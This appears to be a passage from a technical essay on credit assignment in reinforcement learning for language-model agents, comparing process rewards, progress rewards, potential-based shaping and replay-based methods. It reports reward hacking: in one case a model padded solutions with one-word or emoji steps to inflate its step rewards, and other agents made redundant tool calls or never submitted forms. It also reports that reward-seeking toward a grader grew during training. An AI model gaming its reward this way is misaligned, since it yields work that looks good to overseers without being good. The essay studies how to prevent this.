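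The toy model also lets $s$ and $l$ improve with practice at different speeds, so a pattern can win either because it starts out better or because it improves faster. If reward-seeking transfers between kinds of task and task-specific skills don't, then training on enough kinds of task lets reward-seeking take over, even when it is rare at first. The rarer it is, the more kinds of task this takes. The post calls its own assumptions strong and unrealistic, including the division of runs into only two types, and proposes testing them on small trained models.

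Checking is also a habit that an agent can transfer to almost any other task. If it helps slightly on most tasks, varied training could make it much more common than its benefit on any single task would suggest. Checking could therefore increase a lot even if it helps only a little or not at all.

A model's behaviour before reinforcement learning also matters because of the factor $p(1-p)$. This factor is about 0.01 for a behaviour that appears in 1% of runs and 0.25 for one that appears in half of them, so the same advantage has a much smaller effect on the rarer behaviour. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" pattern, in which the strategies a model happens to explore early can determine which one it settles on. Two equally useful habits may end up at very different frequencies just because the model had imitated more examples of one of them.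 Some habits common in reasoning models, such as self-correction, were already present after supervised fine-tuning.

Experiments suggest that reward-seeking may grow during reinforcement learning in one model but not in another. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of o3 from different stages of reinforcement learning and fine-tuned each on invented documents describing the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as its users. The later versions were more likely to follow the grader's preferences over the other authority's. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. This was one small replication, and the two models differ in too many ways to say why the results differed.

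So even when only success is rewarded, a behaviour becoming more common during training is poor evidence that it helps. Researchers can narrow down the explanation by saving some states from early runs and measuring how often the model checks from those same states before and after training. If the rate stays the same while checking becomes more common overall, the model is reaching different states. If the rate rises, training has changed how the model acts in those states, but that could still be a side effect of shared weights or an early accident that the model never unlearned. To find out whether the check is worth making, researchers would also have to compare the outcomes of checking with those of the alternatives.

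## Estimating and rewarding what a single step contributes

Several methods try to estimate how much more often an action leads to success than the alternatives from the same state. They use this difference as the reward, so they reward a check that catches a bug but not an empty one. Some train a model to predict the difference, while others return to the same state and run an alternative action.

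### Scores for unfinished runs

Process reward models, which score each step of a run, often learn from labels that developers estimate by sampling. The developers stop a solution after a given step, have a model finish it $N$ times, and count the $K$ continuations that reach the right answer. The process reward model then learns to predict $K/N$ from the text so far. As Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, point out, such a score describes the whole unfinished solution and not just its latest step:

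$$q_t = P(\text{final answer correct} \mid \text{problem}, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

A step that merely follows a good start therefore scores highly. In the worked example from the theory, 60% of on-track runs and 10% of off-track runs succeed, whether or not they include a check. An accurate process reward model would give a check 0.6 in an on-track run and 0.1 in an off-track run, although the check contributes nothing in either.

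This does little harm when a developer uses the scores to choose between finished answers, since a high score only has to correlate with success. It can do more harm in training. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with PPO, adding various learned scores to the reward for a correct answer. The table shows accuracy on the MATH benchmark.

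| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 24.9% |
| Correct answer | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and a learned score for the whole solution | 30.6% |
| Correct answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answer and step scores, with the "Clip" fix | 30.3% |
| Correct answer and step scores, with the "Delta" fix | 30.7% |
| Correct answer and step scores, with both fixes | 31.4% |

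The 11.2% comes from the first pass through the training data, because performance collapsed later. Nearly every step earned a positive score, so the model could increase its total by writing more steps. On a question about the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote brief steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Solve" (0.93), then kept adding steps that contained a single word or an emoji, for a total reward of about 146.

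The Clip fix subtracts a threshold from each score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain it. The Delta fix subtracts the next step's score from the current one. Training credits a step with its own reward plus all later rewards, so most of these differences cancel, and each step before the last is credited for its own score and the final answer, however many steps follow. Both fixes stopped the collapse, but using them together improved on the plain outcome reward by less than a point.

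The problem persists with more capable judges. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers with software tools. They added Gemini 3.8 Flash's normalised score for each turn, with a weight of 0.5, to the outcome advantage. At first the agent used its tools better and inspected the footage more. Later it reasoned at excessive length and made redundant tool calls, and its step scores kept rising while the quality of its finished work fell.

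On a scale from 0 to 1, the agent trained on outcomes alone scored 0.413 overall. An agent also trained on step scores at a fixed weight did worse on three of the four kinds of task. When the researchers reduced that weight to zero between the 20th and 30th of 50 updates, the overall score rose to 0.447. The benefit was largest on the longest tasks, which took the outcome-only agent more than 60 turns on average. On these, the agent with the reduced weight scored 0.293, compared with 0.201 for the outcome-only agent. The test set had only 26 such tasks, so the size of that gain is uncertain.

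Part of the trouble may be that Zhao and colleagues normalised each score against those of other runs at the same turn number. Two runs can be in very different states at turn 20, so an action could still get a higher reward just because its run was going well.

### Rewarding progress

Subtracting the predicted success before a step from the predicted success after it removes the benefit of a good start. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argued for this kind of reward:

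$$A(s_h, a_h) = Q(s_h, a_h) - Q(s_{h-1}, a_{h-1})$$

$Q(s_h, a_h)$ is the chance of reaching the right answer after taking step $a_h$ from state $s_h$. In the worked example, the check now gets zero reward whether or not the run is on track. Setlur and colleagues describe a search in which the next step in a promising solution lowers its chance of success by 5 points, while the next step in a weaker one raises its chance by 20. Ranking by $Q$ keeps the harmful step and discards the helpful one.

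Rewarding progress adds no new information if progress is measured by the trained model's own chance of success. On average, an outcome reward already reinforces each action according to how much it changes that chance, so adding the same quantity again pushes the model in the same direction. A good estimate could still make training less noisy.

Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a different model, which they call the prover. A step earns a reward if it makes the prover more likely to solve the problem. Neither a very weak nor a very strong prover can be used to distinguish good steps from useless ones, because the weak one fails after almost any step and the strong one succeeds after almost any step, even one that only restates the question.

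One suitable prover makes $K$ attempts and counts as successful if any of them is right. If the original model succeeds with probability $p$, this prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. If a step raises $p$ from 2% to 6%, the chance of success for a prover with four attempts rises from 8% to 22%, so the progress is much easier to detect. On an easier problem, a step that raises $p$ from 50% to 60% raises the prover's chance only from 94% to 97%.

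In training experiments on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. A fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model was the best prover for both models. When the reward was a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in it, the models learned only to rephrase the question.

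Progress rewards measure how a step changes the prover's chance of success, which may differ from how it changes that of the model being trained. For example, a check that finds a bug might be rewarded because the prover can fix the bug, even if the model being trained would ignore it. Setlur and colleagues show that progress rewards help when they distinguish well between the model's steps and don't conflict too much with how those steps affect the model's own chance of success.

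Differences between scores are also noisier than the scores. If a model has a 50% chance of success, an estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 18 points, far more than most steps contribute. A process reward model trained on many examples averages out some of this noise, but its remaining errors could be larger than the effect of a typical check.

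Li and colleagues trained a process reward model to predict both its scores and how reliable each score is. Taking reliability into account improved the choice among 16 candidate answers by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the model. They tested this only for choosing answers, so we don't know whether it would make a better training reward.

### Potential-based shaping

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes how agents exploit rewards for individual steps on a web page by continuing to fill in fields and never submitting the form. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add rewards for intermediate steps without changing which strategy is best.

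The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. For a web form, this could be the share of fields that are correct. Moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting, $\gamma$ is 1. Filling in a field earns a reward, and clearing it costs the same amount, so the agent gains nothing by going in circles.

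Without discounting, the extra rewards in a run of $T$ steps add up to $\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that for runs of limited length, every final state must also have a potential of zero. The total is then $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the run started, so all strategies keep their original ranking even if the designer's potentials are badly wrong.

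The same algebra limits what shaping can do. If a developer adds the shaping rewards to a run's total before GRPO normalises it, every run in the group gets the same constant, which the normalisation removes. If training instead credits each action with the rewards from that point on, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s)$. This sum depends on the state but not the action, so it can reduce noise without changing the average direction of training.

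Setlur's progress reward lacks this guarantee. It rewards a step for the immediate change in the prover's chance of success and doesn't subtract that reward later. The model can therefore learn from good steps in failed runs, but it can also learn bad habits from a misleading prover.

A plain bonus for checking has no such guarantee either, because it depends on the action and nothing later cancels it. Suppose an agent short of turns would succeed 50% of the time if it finished now, but only 45% if it checked first. A bonus of 0.1 makes checking worth 0.55, compared with 0.50 for finishing, so the worse choice earns more. Yi and Song (2026) prove in *HarnessMDP* that a bonus for an action can change the best strategy in this way. They therefore trained their controller, which decides when an agent should check, revise or submit, using only the quality of the finished task.

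Limiting the bonus to the first check does not restore the guarantee. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which runs an agent prefers, and that repeated bonuses can favour longer runs and delay finishing. The developer could restore the guarantee by taking the bonus back at the end of the run, but then the total reward would no longer favour checking.

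Ng and colleagues also proved that any added reward without this form may make a worse strategy optimal, though it won't necessarily do so, unless the designer knows more about the task. The repetition penalty that helped Yao's agent has no guarantee against this either.

One recent method rewards predictors of success and still has a guarantee. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, train a classifier to distinguish the steps of successful robot runs from those of failed ones. The robot's extra reward is

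$$\lambda\,\operatorname{clip}\left(\log\frac{w^+(s,a)}{w^-(s,a)}\right)$$

where $w^+(s,a)$ and $w^-(s,a)$ are how often successful and failed runs take action $a$ in state $s$, and the clip limits the size of the reward. They prove that if actions always have the same consequences, any strategy that maximises the combined reward also maximises success. In their experiments, training large robot models took roughly half as long.

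The classifier sees the state as well as the action. In the worked example, 62% of successful runs and 39% of failed runs contain a check, so a reward based on the check alone would encourage checking. But among on-track states, the ratio $w^+/w^-$ is 3.5 whether or not the agent checks, so checking gets no extra reward. A language agent's classifier would have to recognise from a long record of commands whether the run was on track, which could be much harder.

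### Running the alternative

The most direct way to find out what a step contributes is to go back and take a different step. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used this idea to train agents that answer questions by finding evidence. Their agent can search for passages, read one in full, verify whether the text supports a claim, or give a final answer. A run scores 1 only if the answer is right and the agent lists all the passages needed to support it.

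At a chosen decision, the method works as follows:

1. Restore the tools to the state they were in just before the decision.
2. Take the action the agent originally chose and let a frozen copy of the agent finish the run.
3. Restore the state again, take an alternative action, and let the same frozen copy finish.
4. Subtract the second score from the first.

The copy stays frozen throughout a batch of training data, so a difference between the two results can't come from a change in the agent. On average, the result is the action's credit:

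$$\Delta(h,a) = Q(h,a) - E_{a^0 \sim r_h}\left[Q(h,a^0)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the history before the decision, $a$ is the chosen action, and $r_h$ is the distribution from which the method draws the alternative $a^0$. This compares actions from the same state, as the theory requires, but the choice of $r_h$ is part of the method's design. If a verification and its alternative lead to success equally often, the verification receives no credit, even if verifications are common in successful runs.

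One pair of runs gives only a noisy estimate of an action's effect, because the difference can only be −1, 0 or 1. Suppose the chosen action succeeds 55% of the time and the alternative 45%. If the runs are independent, estimating this 10-point difference with a standard error of 5 points would take about 200 pairs. Meng and colleagues reduce the noise by using the same random draws in both runs where possible, and training also averages over many decisions.

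### Correcting predictions with a sample of replays

Replaying every decision would be very expensive. Meng and colleagues therefore train a predictor on earlier batches to estimate the credit $d_t$ of each action, and replay only some of the decisions. If decision $t$ has a probability $q_t$ of being replayed, its estimated credit is

$$\hat\Delta_t = d_t + \frac{S_t}{q_t}(D_t - d_t)$$

where $S_t$ is 1 if the method replays the decision and 0 if it doesn't, and $D_t$ is the difference in score between the two replayed runs.

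Suppose the predictor gives a useless check a credit of 0.2, and the method has a 25% chance of replaying it. If the check is replayed and both runs get the same score, the estimate becomes $0.2 + 4 \times (0 - 0.2) = -0.6$. If it isn't replayed, the estimate stays at 0.2. The average is $0.25 \times (-0.6) + 0.75 \times 0.2 = 0$, which is correct for a useless check. The predictor can be wrong without biasing the estimate, as long as the researchers fix its predictions before they see the new replays.

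The price is extra variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{q} + \left(\frac{1}{q} - 1\right)(d - \Delta)^2$$

A better predictor shrinks the second term but not the replay noise, $\sigma_D^2$. Rarely replayed decisions can also produce very large corrections. The method more often replays decisions where an error would affect training most and where a replay takes little compute.

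Meng and colleagues tested the estimates in a small artificial environment where they could calculate every action's exact credit. The typical error was 0.116 with the predictor alone and 0.067 with the corrections.

### Why the alternative must not depend on the chosen action

The method draws the alternative using only information from before the decision. If the draw also depended on the chosen action, it could reverse the direction of training.

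Suppose an agent chooses between a precise search that leads to success 60% of the time and a vague one that does so 40% of the time. If a method compares both with the same alternative, which succeeds 50% of the time, their credits are +10 and −10 points, and training favours the precise search. If the method instead compares the precise search with an alternative that succeeds 70% of the time, and the vague search with one that succeeds 10% of the time, the credits become −10 and +30 points, and training favours the vague search.

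The general reason is that the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1. Let $\pi(a \mid h)$ be the agent's probability of choosing $a$, and $B(h)$ the alternative's average success rate. The contribution of $B(h)$ to the average update is

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,\nabla\log\pi(a \mid h)\,B(h) = B(h)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a \mid h) = 0$$

If the alternative depends on the chosen action, $B$ can't be factored out of the sum, and its contribution is generally no longer zero. When the alternative is independent of the action, the average update equals the one from the outcome reward. Like shaping, replay therefore keeps the agent's existing goal, and it is meant to show more clearly which decisions served that goal.

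### Results on questions that need several pieces of evidence

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with eight random seeds per method. Each run was limited to 100 million generated tokens, including those from replays. The table shows joint exact match, the share of questions with both the right answer and the complete evidence.

| Training method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
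| GRPO | 49.30% | 29.50% | 48.05% |
| Same constraints as Meng's method, but no replays | 51.83% | 31.03% | 50.36% |
| Same replay access, used to train a step score | 52.52% | 32.96% | 50.36% |
| C3, another method that runs alternatives | 55.82% | 35.93% | 52.38% |
| Meng's method | 56.71% | 36.82% | 52.17% |

The most informative comparison is with the baseline that had the same replay access. It trained a step score on the replay results and used it as the advantage, without the correction. Meng's method beat this baseline by 4.19 points on HotpotQA and 3.86 on MuSiQue. C3 came within a point of Meng's method on both and was slightly ahead on 2Wiki, so this correction isn't the only way to make good use of alternatives.

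Most of the gain on HotpotQA came from finding complete evidence. The overlap between the agent's answers and the correct ones was only half a point higher than with the replay baseline. On MuSiQue, joint exact match fell by 1.10 points without credit for verification, 1.18 without credit for searches, and 0.68 without credit for reading. Rewarding verifications according to their measured effect therefore seems to have helped a little, although Yao's bonus for any check had no clear benefit. The agents and tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

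The agent also became better at noticing missing evidence. In one test, the question asked for the city where a museum's founder was born, and the passages named both her and the city. When the researchers deleted the passage about her birth, the baseline still named the city, while Meng's agent checked the claim and reported that the evidence was missing. Across four kinds of edit that changed the meaning of the evidence, Meng's agent responded correctly 69.4% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the baseline.

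The benefit of a single training update is much less certain. Meng and colleagues performed one update with their method and one with another baseline, using the same starting model and replay records. Their method's advantage was 0.12 points on HotpotQA (95% confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.41) and 0.36 on MuSiQue (−0.09 to +0.79), and both intervals include zero. Using the raw replay differences gave a larger gain on MuSiQue after one update but did worse over a full training run. The researchers attribute this to the higher variance of the raw differences, which can produce a lucky step but makes a long sequence of steps less reliable.

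### The cost of replay and where it is impossible

With the same number of generated tokens, Meng's method used about 14% more computation than training without replays, but replays took up much of that token budget. When both methods trained on the same number of original runs, replay roughly doubled the computation. On MuSiQue, C3 and a simpler version that replayed all decisions at the same rate both did better at the highest level of computation compared.

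Replay takes more compute when runs are long. A decision halfway through a 64-turn run needs two continuations of about 32 turns each, which together take as much compute as another full run. Replaying every decision in that run this way would take about as much compute as 64 extra runs, so for a command-line agent it would be practical to replay only a small sample of decisions.

Replays also depend on the accuracy of the test that scores them. When the researchers corrupted 20% of the verifier's labels, joint exact match on MuSiQue fell to 30.21%, about the same as the replay baseline's 30.09%. The weak tests that Yao and colleagues found in many command-line tasks would cause a similar problem.

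Some decisions can't be replayed. An agent can't unsend an email to a customer, and a live website may change between the two runs. Meng and colleagues avoided this problem by using a local search service that always returned the same results. In other settings, developers would need an isolated copy of the service or a realistic simulation.

*Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) explains that giving a language model the same text again doesn't exactly restore its earlier internal state. Rounding differences, which depend on how the computer groups and splits the calculations, slightly change the probabilities of the next token.

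Where a run can't be replayed with a different action, a learned simulator could predict what would have happened. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, train a model to make this prediction from an observed run, changing the action but keeping the same chance events. They found this easier to learn than simulating a new run from scratch when the environment is harder to predict than the effect of the action. The agent's training then depends on the simulator being right about actions the agent didn't try.

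### Tracing credit through the verifier's checks

*VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to individual actions without extra runs, using the program that decides whether a run succeeded. For a flight-booking task, that program might check that the agent completed the booking, stayed within the budget and chose the right route. *VICT* links each check to the actions that affected it, such as those that changed the relevant data or revealed the relevant evidence, and adds a limited correction to the advantages of those actions. When it can't establish a link, it leaves the outcome advantage unchanged.

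With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, VICT succeeded on 91.0% of household tasks in the text-based environment ALFWorld, compared with 72.8% for GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the success rates were 81.7% for VICT and 56.8% for GRPO.

Li and colleagues describe a link as a condition for receiving credit, not proof that the action caused success. Listing an irrelevant folder would earn no extra credit, because it has no connection to anything the verifier checks. But a useful check by the agent could also earn no extra credit if the method links only the later repair to the result. Developers must also be able to break the verifier into separate conditions, which they can't do with an AI judge that returns a single score.

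### Asking the model in hindsight

Another method measures how knowing the outcome changes the probability of an action. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) has the model score each of its actions twice, once with the original context and once with the final result added. It uses the ratio of the two scores to adjust the action's credit. This requires extra scoring but no new runs.

The idea has a sound basis in probability. By Bayes' rule,

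$$\frac{P(a \mid s, \text{success})}{P(a \mid s)} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}$$

so the true ratio would show how much the action changes the chance of success from that state. A language model's scores are only a guess at these probabilities, however, and Chakrabarti and Indurthi say that their weights represent relevance to the outcome, not causal contribution. Their 1.5-billion-parameter agent succeeded on 96.35% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.43% of WebShop tasks. The results they compare it with mostly come from other papers, so differences in setup may explain some of its advantage.

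There is evidence that such scores can be poor guesses. He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, took 400 mathematics solutions and had the models that wrote them rescore every token after being told that the solution was right, and again after being told that it was wrong. An action's original probability is an average of its probabilities given success and given failure, so if one is higher than the original, the other should be lower. Yet among tokens whose probability changed noticeably in both cases, 91% to 96% moved in the same direction. Many of the largest changes affected words such as "Wait" and "Therefore", while numbers and mathematical symbols changed little. RELACE scores whole actions and shows the model the final observation instead of a verdict, so it may be less prone to this problem, but a developer should test that before using hindsight scores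 to reward checks.
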